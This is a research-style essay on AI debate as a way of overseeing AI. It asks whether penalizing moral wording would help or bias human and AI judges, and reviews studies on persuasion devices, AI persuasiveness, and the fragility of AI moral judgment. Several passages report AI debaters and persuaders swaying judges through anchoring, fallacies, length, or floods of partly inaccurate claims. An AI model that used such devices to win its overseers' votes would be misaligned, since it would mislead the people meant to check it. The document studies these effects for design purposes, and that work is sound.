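Liu and colleagues produced the 8.6-point shift in debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each spoke three times, to describe the scene, argue and rebut, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In the altered debates, one debater's argument and rebuttal used a device meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment: anchoring (planting an early idea that colours later ones), a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. The debater accusing the culprit used the device in half of the altered debates, and the other debater used it in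 the rest.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.6-point effect is 2.9 to 14.2, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant, because too few people judged each device. Liu and colleagues also kept an altered debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI models and had swayed none in the opposite direction. Ordinary jargon and padding may therefore have a smaller effect.

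After voting, the judges said whether either side had seemed biased. Only 88 of them (30%) correctly identified the side using the device. Those 88 had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Since each side had the device equally often, a judge unaffected by it should have voted for the side using it about half the time. So the judges who noticed the device may have resisted it completely. But a judge who has already voted against a side is probably more likely to call it biased.

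None of the four devices was moral or outraged wording, though the fallacies came closest. The seven that debaters used included moral equivalence, which treats a minor fault as equal to a serious one, and begging the question, which Bentham accused loaded names of doing. But the 7.1 points cover all seven fallacies together, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so we can't tell from them whether a loaded name would sway a judge. To spare participants discomfort, the researchers also left out stories about serious crimes, where an accuser would have had the most reason to sound outraged.

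Moral wording is probably easier to notice than anchoring. Most readers can see that "butchers" is meant to sway them. If noticing such wording protects people from its influence, outrage may be less dangerous to a debate than jargon. But a judge who notices a word like "exploits" still has to work out whether the hospital is exploiting anyone.

Other features of the debates mattered about as much as the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues had found an advantage for the second speaker, so the direction of this effect may depend on the format. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on factors like motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer might do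 more good by directing judges to the hospital's file than by removing words from the speeches.

### The same argument with more or less emotion

Suppose two members of parliament give speeches supporting the same animal welfare bill, one moving and the other dry. A reader finds the moving speech more convincing. If someone rewrites the moving speech in a drier style but keeps its content, will the reader still find it more convincing?

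Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether emotional wording changes how convincing readers find an argument, using 250 pairs of English and German arguments. They had GPT-4o make the emotional argument less emotional, the dry one more emotional, or both, and then asked readers to compare the new pairs. They didn't show readers two versions of the same argument, because readers might then have applied their general opinions about whether emotion belongs in arguments.

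Changing how emotional an argument was did not change the reader's judgment in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on where the arguments came from. In the three sets of parliamentary speeches, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points on average. On an online debate portal, it helped and hurt equally often, each in about 18% of cases. In a collection of German arguments about subjects such as health and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that many of those topics call for factual evidence, which makes emotion less useful or even harmful.

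These figures measure how convincing readers found the arguments, and nobody checked whether the more convincing argument was the better one. The two arguments in each pair supported the same side, so a reader who switched to preferring the other argument wasn't changing sides. Some of the switches would probably have happened anyway, since people asked twice to choose between two similarly convincing arguments don't always give the same answer.

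The study also combined all emotions into one measure of intensity. Earlier research on German arguments, which Chen and Eger cite, found that joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Outrage is a kind of anger, so results for emotion in general may overstate how persuasive outrage is.

The more serious gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they didn't separate justified emotion from unjustified emotion. If emotion made 20 in every 100 arguments more convincing, the data would show the same 20% whether readers were judging better or being fooled. Readers would be judging better if all 20 arguments described real suffering that the dry versions made easy to overlook, and that would count against a penalty. If all 20 were false alarms, readers would be fooled, which would count in favour of one.

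In one of their checks, crowdworkers compared 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites with the originals and rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average for keeping the content. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove emotion by rewriting. But a score of 4 allowed minor differences in content, and a reader could easily count the change from "exploits" to "enrols without consent" as minor.

### Loaded language, insults and outrage

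Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) report the largest recent experiment on loaded wording in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*. They showed 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland eight short statements about climate change, four known to be true and four known to be false. Five of the eight used one of seven persuasion techniques, and the other three were plain. Participants rated how much they agreed with each main claim on a six-point scale.

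The techniques lowered agreement by about 0.10 points overall. They took 0.15 points off agreement with true claims, while the drop for false claims, 0.04, was too small to distinguish from zero. The techniques had very different effects, however, and the average conceals the ones that matter most here:

| Technique | Example | Effect on agreement with true claims | Effect on agreement with false claims |
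|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | "It is foolish to…" | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Name-calling | "paid lobbyists who do not care whether they tell the truth" | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Appeal to authority | "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment that…" | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.17 |

Loaded language made people slightly more sceptical of true and false claims alike, so it didn't make them worse at telling the two apart. Name-calling made them a little worse at this, because it reduced agreement with true claims twice as much as with false ones. The technique in the table that increased agreement with false claims was a calm sentence about experts, which a detector of moral words would not flag.

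If debate judges react like these readers, a penalty on insults may be unnecessary, because a debater that loses votes by calling people liars will learn to stop without one. A penalty changes what a debater learns only when the wording wins votes.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The effects are tiny compared with the 1.19-point gap between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. Bruns and colleagues used stock phrases to add the techniques to their statements, which made the statements longer and harder to understand. A trained debater would choose its loaded words more skilfully. There was also no opponent to rebut the statements. "Foolish" isn't a moral word, though the line about lobbyists is a moral accusation and comes fairly close to the outrage in "butchers".

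Research on social media might seem to point the other way. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), Killian McLoughlin, William Brady and colleagues analysed more than a million Facebook links and about 44,000 Twitter posts, and ran two experiments. Sources of misinformation provoked more outrage than trustworthy sources. Outrage helped misinformation spread at least as much as it helped real news, and people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first.

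But people can share a story to warn their friends or to show which side they are on, without deciding whether it is true. A debate judge has to give a verdict and normally reads both sides first. The finding about sharing unread stories is therefore more worrying for social media companies than for people who design debates, though it would matter more for debates if judges skimmed the arguments.

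### Moral appeals compared with facts

In *The Moral Debater* (2022), Milad Alshomary and colleagues built a system that argued about controversial topics while stressing chosen values, such as care, fairness or loyalty. They asked liberals and conservatives to assess the arguments. Moral framing seemed to have the most effect on readers whose beliefs the argument challenged, which is worrying if developers want judges to change their minds only for good reasons. However, the study was small, and its system was far weaker than today's models.

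Moral appeals did comparatively badly in a much larger experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), had AI models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies in each conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Models told to use moral reframing, or arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did significantly worse than models told only to be persuasive.

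Moral reframing's poor result doesn't show that moral words put people off. Moral reframing is a strategy for choosing arguments, and a model with the basic instruction could use any number of moral words. The models told to supply information also made the most checkable claims, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive, so moral reframing may have done badly only because it left less room for facts.

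When one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with skilled people, including world champion debaters. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. They also averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had been coached on how the AI had beaten them.

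Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, more than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how many inaccurate claims the partner made.

In all the opinion experiments, the AI models were instructed to supply information, so there was no comparison group of models using moral appeals. The nearest comparison is among the human persuaders, who reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or sympathetic listening in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they built on facts. The AI models used fewer emphatic words than people did but persuaded more.

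In a separate experiment on charity, a model instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. The people it talked to also rated it higher for stirring their emotions, but they rated it higher on everything, perhaps because it had convinced them. If the ratings are right, a debater can arouse strong feeling by describing what happened, as Baldwin did with the cotton and the whip, and a penalty on moral words would not prevent that.

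A developer who believes these results should worry less about a debater that says "exploits" than about one that makes 37 plausible claims in neutral wording. Penalizing moral words could make judges slightly easier to mislead if debaters used the space for more claims. In a debate, unlike in these conversations, an opponent can expose a false claim. But refuting a claim usually takes more space than making it, so the opponent will run out of space first unless the developer limits how many claims each side can make.

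### AI judges and retold dilemmas

Many debates will have an AI judge, which may react to wording differently from a person. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Another model altered each dilemma in 11 ways, and the four models decided who was at fault.

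Trivial edits to a dilemma, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is about what we would expect by chance, because 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged an unedited dilemma again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

None of the 11 alterations changed only the moral wording. One added a sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and another added that everyone the narrator had talked to said the narrator "did the right thing". Both contain moral words, but the first also shows that the narrator is defensive, and the second reports other people's approval. Self-justification often made the models blame the narrator more. The retellings removed the forum's slang, including its rude word for a person in the wrong, but they also changed the narration or the closing question, so we can't tell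 which change altered the verdicts.

The results are still evidence against a penalty that rewrites speeches. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that all of them preserved the central moral conflict. Yet retelling changed about one verdict in four. So a rewrite that careful people accept as faithful can change an AI judge's decision, and a developer who checks rewrites only for accuracy may not notice the change.

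The verdicts also changed most in morally ambiguous cases, especially when the model had originally blamed nobody. Developers are most likely to want a debate about such cases.

An instruction to ignore moral wording may also change verdicts simply because it changes the prompt. Changes to the prompt, such as asking for the explanation before the verdict, altered verdicts even more than changes to the story did. Two versions of the prompt that both asked for a set format produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A developer who saw verdicts change after adding the instruction might therefore wrongly conclude that the judge had been relying on moral words. To rule this out, the developer would also need to test an irrelevant instruction of similar length.

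Chen and Eger found a similar effect when they gave their pairs of arguments to 11 AI models. Like people, most models kept the same judgment in more than half of cases and, when they changed it, more often favoured the more emotional version. But when the example answer in the prompt mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5-turbo and the smallest model began to favour the less emotional version. Chen and Eger suspect that the example led the two models to treat emotion itself as a fallacy. The models were also bad at matching the majority view of human readers on particular pairs of arguments, so a developer who tests a penalty on AI judges can't safely assume that human judges will respond the same way.

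All of these models are well behind current ones, which may be less swayed by wording. The method is easy to repeat, and a developer should use it to test a new model before trusting that model to judge moral debates.

### Which findings carry over to moral questions

Rhetoric can probably also move human judges in moral debates, even when an opponent replies. Debaters can use length and jargon on any subject, and a judge who has no physical evidence may depend more on presentation. The results for retold dilemmas apply most directly, because those dilemmas were already moral questions, though they were personal quarrels and the judges were AI models. Most of the political issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used also have no answer key, so their experiments measured what changes people's opinions on such questions, but not whether the new opinions were better.

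The results about accuracy don't carry over to moral questions in the same way. Bruns and colleagues could show that name-calling blurred the difference between true and false claims because they knew which claims were true. Nobody has a corresponding list of which vaccine trials are morally permissible.

Liu and colleagues used a more helpful measure, which doesn't need an answer key. They counted how often verdicts went to the side with the device, whichever suspect that side was accusing. A developer could have the debater arguing against the trial use the word "exploits" in half of the debates, and count votes the same way. This would show whether the word influences judges, but wouldn't settle whether that influence is appropriate.

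Developers can learn more by testing judges on the factual questions in a moral debate. After the debate, they could ask judges whether the hospital intended anyone to die and whether the residents had agreed to take part. If judges who had read "massacre" were more likely to say that the deaths were intended, the word misled them, whatever the right moral verdict is.

They could also change the facts behind a moral word. In one version of the hospital's file, the residents never agreed to anything. In the other, they all volunteered in writing while still well. Both debaters can see the file, and the debater against the trial says "exploits" in half of the debates about each version and uses neutral wording in the rest. If the word wins eight extra votes in every hundred in both versions, the judges are responding to it whether or not the facts support it, and a penalty would correct that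 mistake. If it wins eight extra votes when the residents never agreed and none when they volunteered, the judges are treating "exploits" as a claim and checking it, and a general penalty would take away information they use well.

The developers can run this experiment without deciding whether the trial is permissible. They only have to assume that the charge of exploitation is weaker when the residents volunteered. The experiment would also compare justified and unjustified wording, which Chen and Eger's study doesn't do. A follower of Bentham could still object to the second result, arguing that judges who already knew the residents had never agreed shouldn't have needed the word. The experiment can't answer that objection, because the objection is about what ought to move a judge.

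Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that moral wording misleads judges remains weak. The evidence is better for limiting the length of speeches and the number of unsupported factual claims, and those limits would apply equally to both debaters in the care-home case.

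## Whether neutral wording favours consequentialist answers

Unlike a limit on the length of speeches, a penalty on moral wording may affect the two debaters in the care-home case differently, even if the same rule covers both. The debater who says the trial violates the residents' rights seems to need moral words more than the debater who says it will save 300 lives. If so, the penalty would push judges towards consequentialist answers whether or not those answers are right.

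Neutral wording could favour consequentialist answers in three ways. The case against the consequentialist answer may contain more moral words and so be penalized more. Judges may overlook a duty that no debater names. Or neutral prose may make judges feel detached, so that they notice the duty but care less about it. Each problem would need a different remedy. Most of the evidence comes from studies that weren't about AI debate.

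### What a charge per word does to an even debate

Suppose a developer tells an AI judge to mark debaters down for moral words, and each such word lowers a debater's log-odds of winning by 0.05. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a debater with an even chance has log-odds of 0.) The debater against the trial uses six moral words, among them "rights", "duty" and "exploits", and the debater in favour uses two. The six words cost 0.30 and the two words cost 0.10, which leaves the debater against the trial 0.20 behind. If the debate would otherwise have been even, that debater's chance of winning becomes

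1 / (1 + *e*^0.20) ≈ 0.45

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones. Only the difference between the two debaters' moral word counts matters. If both used six moral words, the deductions would cancel out, however large they were. If one used four more than the other, that debater would win about 450 of every 1,000 evenly matched debates instead of 500.

Training could hide the problem. Instead of arguing from rights, the debater against the trial could say that news of it would frighten families away from care homes and vaccines, so that more people would die in the end. That argument needs hardly any moral words, so a model that loses votes for saying "rights" would learn to prefer it. The two sides might then win equally often, and a developer who checked only the verdicts would see no bias. But judges would hear consequentialist arguments from both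 sides, and neither side would give them a reason to reject a trial whose results really were better on balance.

### Do consequentialists need fewer moral words?

Both kinds of argument rest on a moral principle, but the debater in favour of the trial can usually leave its principle unstated, because hardly any judge doubts that saving more lives is better. The debater against the trial has to state the rule about consent and explain why it should outweigh 297 lives.

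When consequentialists do spell out their reasoning, they use many moral words, such as "harm" and "suffering". Those who care how benefits are distributed may also say that the residents bear more than their fair share of the risk. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list that researchers often use to find moral language, contains "harm", "suffer" and "benefit" as well as "duty" and "rights". A detector that relied on it would flag a debater for saying that the trial benefits 300 people and harms three.

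The "moral" messages that psychologists write for experiments can also be largely about outcomes. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) used moral and nonmoral messages against two technologies. The moral message about crime surveillance used keywords such as "harm", "misuse" and "damage", and the one about hiring algorithms used "immoral", "bias" and "consequences". The nonmoral messages were about money and inefficiency. Penalizing the vocabulary of these moral messages would therefore also penalize many consequentialist arguments.

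Published counts of moral words in the two kinds of argument are hard to find, and the closest evidence is indirect. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to argue about dilemmas such as killing one person to save several, and to rate how acceptable the act was. They used a classifier to measure how much each argument focused on harm. Arguments that focused on harm more came with slightly lower ratings (correlations between −0.16 and −0.19), perhaps because they were concerned with the person who would be sacrificed. So even the language of harm, which consequentialists also use readily, was slightly more common in arguments against the sacrifice.

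Human graders might treat the two sides differently even if the counts were equal. Kreps and Monin (2014), in *Core Values Versus Common Sense*, had people read speakers' opinions and judge how far each speaker's view rested on core moral values. Some speakers cited costs and benefits, and others appealed to rights and duties. For example, someone might oppose the death penalty because it is expensive and doesn't prevent crime, or because we have no right to end other people's lives. Readers thought the speakers who cited costs and benefits were taking less of a moral stance. In one experiment with lines from presidential State of the Union addresses, consequence-based statements seemed slightly less moral even than statements with no justification, as Kreps explains in *making moral arguments*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

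If graders hear arguments in this way, they may flag "The hospital has no right to do this" but not "The benefits justify the risk", although both are moral judgments. A detector trained on their labels would do the same. But Kreps and Monin also found that speakers who appealed to rights and duties seemed more committed and more authentic. A developer assigns an AI debater its side, so the debater doesn't deserve votes for seeming committed. If judges give it votes for that anyway, the deontological side has an unfair advantage, and a penalty would remove some of it.

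The penalty that a Kantian could accept, which exempts plain statements of principle, would shrink the difference in counts. Suppose four of the six moral words used by the debater against the trial in the invented example belong to such statements, as does one of the two used by the debater in favour. The penalty then applies to two words from the debater against and one from the debater in favour, and the debater against has a 49% chance of winning instead of 45%. A developer could also require both sides to state the principle they rely on. The debater in favour would have to say something like "A hospital may expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement if this saves more lives." Many judges would find that harder to accept than the forecast alone.

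### Duties that nobody names

Debaters may still leave a principle out, and a rewriting model may remove one. The judge then has to work out from the facts that somebody has a duty. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether AI models recognize duties that aren't stated outright. One set of sentences describes people doing what their roles require, such as a laboratory technician who says "So I keep samples sealed until testing." The other describes ordinary acts that nobody has to perform, such as playing with a boy's toy cars. Park and colleagues showed models the sentences with and without words such as "must", "should" and "ought to", and asked whether each one expressed an obligation. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model labelled as obligations.

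| Model | Duties, without "must" etc. | Duties, with "must" etc. | Ordinary acts, without | Ordinary acts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 99% | 4% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma-9B | 90% | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 39% | 97% | 2% | 88% |

GPT-4o missed nearly all the duties unless a word like "must" marked them. But those words also made it call almost every ordinary act an obligation, including playing with toy cars, so it was responding to the wording rather than the duty. An AI judge that did the same would overlook real duties in neutral speeches and accept imaginary ones in moralized speeches, so dropping the penalty would replace one kind of mistake with another.

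Two of the smaller models recognized at least 90% of the duties unaided. They may have been reacting to the format, since the duty sentences began by stating a role and the ordinary ones didn't. Adding "must" also affected people's judgments, though less than it affected GPT-4o's. When 100 people rated similar sentences on a scale up to 5, it raised the average from 3.1 to 4.2 for duties and from 1.9 to 3.3 for ordinary acts.

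Labelling a sentence is a different task from judging a debate. The technician's sentence describes what the technician does without stating that anyone has to do it, so a model that answers "no" may be reading it correctly. The motion about the vaccine trial is about what the hospital *may* do, so the judge knows to look for duties. A judge also reads several speeches instead of one line, and the false alarms became rarer in longer texts for some of the models that Park and colleagues tested.

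In a part of the study that comes closer to judging, Park and colleagues wrote 110 short conflicts, such as one in which a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has to leave town for a family emergency. They asked models whether the volunteer still had to keep the promise. The models gave much the same answers whether or not the story contained words like "must". This offers some reassurance to anyone who wants to penalize such words, though the stories still mentioned the promise. A neutral speech that didn't mention that the residents could not refuse would be a harder test.

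Park and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they gave the models four labelled examples and asked them to explain their reasoning, the average rate of false alarms on ordinary acts fell from 88% to 28%. The test sentences contained words like "must", so the result doesn't show whether examples would help a model notice duties that nobody has named. A developer could easily test this by showing the judge a few solved cases of that kind before the debate.

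Explicitly naming an outcome can affect people's judgments, just as naming a duty can. According to *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, Kusev and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one life for several when the text stated the outcomes more explicitly. A penalty on moral wording lets the debater in favour repeat "300 lives" as often as the length limit allows, but penalizes even a single mention of "the right to refuse".

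Neutral wording might also make the question seem less moral. Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 4,700 Americans in all. Their moral and nonmoral messages were about equally good at turning people against the technologies. But people said their position was more closely connected to their beliefs about right and wrong after the moral messages, and less closely after the nonmoral ones. The decreases were between 0.10 and 0.20 standard deviations, and the smallest was only marginally significant. A judge who starts to see the vaccine trial as a practical problem may be quicker to settle it by adding up harms and benefits.

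The effects are small, and the two kinds of message made different arguments. One warned of harm and discrimination, and the other of expense. A judge might well stop thinking about morality after hearing only about money, but a penalty on moral wording wouldn't turn an argument about consent into one about money. The experiments would be more relevant to the penalty if both messages had given the same reasons in different words.

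The judge's outlook probably matters too. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports that moral appeals worked better than nonmoral ones on people who already saw an issue in moral terms, and worse on people who didn't. So penalizing moral language could hurt the debater arguing against the trial if the judge already sees the issue in moral terms, and help that debater if the judge doesn't.

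### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

A language learned later in life often feels less emotional, so researchers can study detachment by testing bilingual people. In the footbridge dilemma, most people refuse to push a man off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even though it is the only way to save five workers. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people made substantially more utilitarian decisions about such dilemmas in a foreign language, and argued that the language had dulled their emotions. If neutral wording dulls a judge's emotions, it might also make the judge's decisions more utilitarian.

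Researchers have since pooled many studies of this foreign-language effect, and they disagree about when it occurs:

- Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, combined 15 articles on moral dilemmas and risky choices. They found a reliable effect that didn't depend on the type of problem or on how well people spoke the language.
- Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the effect in footbridge dilemmas, but found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the utilitarian option.
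- Circi, Russo and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that proficiency made no difference to the moral effect, but that the similarity between a person's two languages did.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a meta-analysis that found the moral effect only in personal dilemmas, which involve direct contact with the victim. Even there, it was below the usual threshold for a small effect. A later review of 57 studies, *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), also describes the results as inconsistent. The care-home trial is hard to classify as personal or impersonal, because somebody would have to inject the residents by hand, but the judge only decides whether a hospital may go ahead.

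The effect has at least three possible explanations, set out by Del Maschio and colleagues. A foreign language may make people think more carefully, weaken their emotions, or make moral norms harder to recall, since people learn most norms as children in their first language. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* examines the last two. Some evidence favours the explanation based on norms. Italian speakers who also spoke Venetian, a regional language, had similar emotional responses in both languages but made different decisions about the footbridge dilemma. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* also extends the effect to regional languages. Comprehension may matter too, according to *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023), which studied Russian speakers of English.

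The explanation affects what a developer should expect. If a foreign language makes people more careful, the utilitarian answers may be the better ones, but several studies count against that explanation. They use process dissociation, which adds dilemmas in which the harmful act doesn't bring better results. By comparing answers across all the dilemmas, researchers can estimate separately how much people care about avoiding harm and how much they care about results. One study that Del Maschio and colleagues review found that a foreign language lowered people's concern about harm without raising their concern for results. Two others found that it lowered both.

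Someone who comes to care less about everything can still push the man more often if their concern about harming him falls further than their concern for the five workers. If neutral wording worked like this, a judge might approve the vaccine trial while caring less about both the residents' consent and the 300 lives. The verdict would look consequentialist, but no consequentialist should want a judge to care less about saving lives.

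Still, neutral wording is only loosely comparable to a foreign language. A judge who reads "enrols" instead of "exploits" is still reading a familiar language, in which "die" and "unable to refuse" keep their usual force. The people in these experiments who refused to push the man were usually responding to a plain description that didn't call the act cruel. Most readers in Chen and Eger's experiment judged arguments the same way after a rewrite had made them more or less emotional.

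### Groups of models that favour the greater good

The most relevant evidence on detachment in AI models comes from Keshmirian and colleagues. They gave dilemmas to six models. Each model worked either alone or in a group of two or three copies, which discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Each copy rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. On personal dilemmas, the groups were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. All six models moved in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly on impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch.

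Groups of people also shift towards consequentialist verdicts after discussion, and one proposed explanation is that discussion reduces stress and negative emotion. Keshmirian and colleagues therefore measured the emotional tone, abstractness and focus on harm of the models' arguments. They concluded that none of these features explained the models' shift, which is evidence against the simple explanation that calm language leads to consequentialist verdicts.

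The detailed results, however, conflict on whether the group arguments were more neutral than the solo ones. One classifier labelled 51% of the group arguments as neutral, compared with 37% of the solo ones, while the share expressing disgust fell from 39% to 19%. By this measure, the tone became more neutral as the ratings rose. A second classifier found that neutral arguments became less common (from 82% to 62%) and approving ones more common (from 12% to 33%). Either way, the judgment may have affected the tone, since a model that has come to rate a killing as acceptable would probably express less disgust at it.

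Moral language can have little effect on a model's rating, as one of the published discussions shows. An enemy forces a parent to choose which of two children to hand over for experiments. One copy of the model writes that the choice is "deeply troubling and violates fundamental human rights", but then cites the parent's desperation and the human capacity to heal after trauma, and rates the choice 7 out of 7 for acceptability, the highest possible score.

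The copies in these groups were trying to agree, whereas AI debaters defend fixed sides and a separate judge decides. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that dissent might counteract the shift, and a debate always includes dissent. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that AI debates will drift towards utilitarian answers just because several models take part.

### The leanings that models bring and pass on

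An AI judge's own leanings may matter more than a debate's wording. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds. Reasoning given before a decision leaned towards deontological reasons, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable, while explanations given afterwards leaned towards consequentialist reasons, such as saving more lives.

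If the judge gives its verdict first, its explanation may sound consequentialist whatever wording the debaters used. This could easily mislead a developer who reads the explanations to find out whether neutral wording has biased the judge. Samway and colleagues also found that every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size, and that the pattern was stronger in more capable models. The care-home trial sets three deaths against 300 lives, so a capable AI judge may focus on numbers before either debater has said anything.

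AI judges may also be slow to change their initial stance. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether to take bone marrow from a patient to save four others from paralysis when the procedure would paralyse the donor. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side as judges or debaters, even though the instructions allowed a tie. Judges also tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. With such a judge, a penalty on wording might hardly change the verdicts, and the developer could mistake the judge's own leaning for a fair result.

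The wording of the motion may matter as much as the wording of the speeches. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three small models about the same acts in two ways. One version cited a social rule and asked whether the act was acceptable, and the other asked the models to consider the outcomes. Shi found one pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked which version they had read and a separate pattern that tracked their verdict. When Shi strengthened or reversed the first pattern, the verdicts changed. On new phrasings, however, a simple keyword detector identified the type of question better than the internal pattern did (75% against 59%), so the models may have been relying heavily on surface cues. Either way, a developer who writes "Do the benefits of this trial outweigh its harms?" at the top of the debate may bias it more than any penalty would.

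Models can also pass their leanings on to people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that followed either deontological or utilitarian principles. People moved towards the principles of the model they talked to. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in concern for moral rules and about 1.0 in concern for results. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.5 and 0.7.

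So if a penalty led debaters to rely mostly on consequentialist arguments, people who judged many debates might start to give duties less weight in other decisions too. The effect would probably be weaker than in this experiment, where each person heard from one model that always argued the same way. But an opposing debater protects the judge only if the two debaters appeal to different principles, and that protection would be lost if the penalty led both to argue from results.

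### An experiment that would measure the tilt

A direct test would use motions on which duties and results conflict. The same AI debaters would argue each motion with and without the penalty, and they would know about the penalty in advance so that they could adapt their speeches to it. Each side would speak first half of the time. The test would measure how much the penalty changes the share of verdicts that go to the consequentialist side.

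The developer could separate the three possible causes with further comparisons:

- To find the cost of extra moral words, keep the speeches exactly the same and vary only whether the judge deducts for moral words.
- To find out whether judges overlook unnamed duties, use neutral speeches with and without one plain sentence that states the duty.
- To find the effect of mood, keep the facts and the moral claims and vary only how emotional the speeches are.

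Some motions should give the consequentialist side reason to use angry language. For example, a hospital might withhold a cheap drug because of a promise to its manufacturer, and the debater arguing from results could call the resulting deaths a scandal. If the penalty hurts that debater as much as it hurts one arguing from duties, it penalizes strong language generally and doesn't favour consequentialism. Other motions should involve breaking a rule without any gain, as in process dissociation. If judges also become more tolerant of those acts, neutral wording has weakened their concern for duties without making them better at weighing results.

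The experiment would need about 1,600 debates with the penalty and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% at the usual significance level. That is easy with AI judges but expensive with human ones. For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited 369 people for their study using detective stories.

### When a tilt is an error

Suppose the experiment shows that a penalty lowers the deontological side's share from 50% to 45%. That fall alone wouldn't show whether the verdicts got better or worse. The penalty may have corrected judges who had been voting for the side that said "exploits" because of how the word sounds, as Bentham would suspect, or who had stopped thinking when they heard the word "rights", as Greene would suspect. But if judges had been giving consent about the right weight, the penalty made their verdicts worse.

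An even split isn't a safe target either, because the right share depends on which motions people debate. If most motions concerned trials like the one at the care home, the deontological side might be right nearly every time. The judge may also be biased to begin with. When Shi asked one of the small models about outcomes, it accepted only 18% of the acts labelled acceptable in the benchmarks. For a judge with that bias, a push towards consequentialist answers might be an improvement.

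The judges could provide some evidence about which verdicts are better. After they vote on a neutral debate, the developer could show them the moralized version of the same speeches and ask whether they want to change their vote and why. If many switch and say something like "I hadn't thought about the fact that they can't refuse," they had missed a relevant reason because of the neutral wording, and the tilt was an error by their own standards. If they switch but can't name anything new, the moral words probably swayed them without informing them, and their original verdict deserves more trust. Other judges should read the versions in the opposite order, since people may prefer whichever they read last.

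## Whether penalties silence truthful reports of wrongdoing

A penalty can also keep facts from the judge. Suppose hospital staff have already taken blood from the care-home residents to see who is fit enough for the vaccine trial. A nurse who was there wrote in the file, "Two of us held Mr Hale's arm down while he cried. It was abuse." The hospital's summary of the same morning reads, "Samples were obtained with staff assistance."

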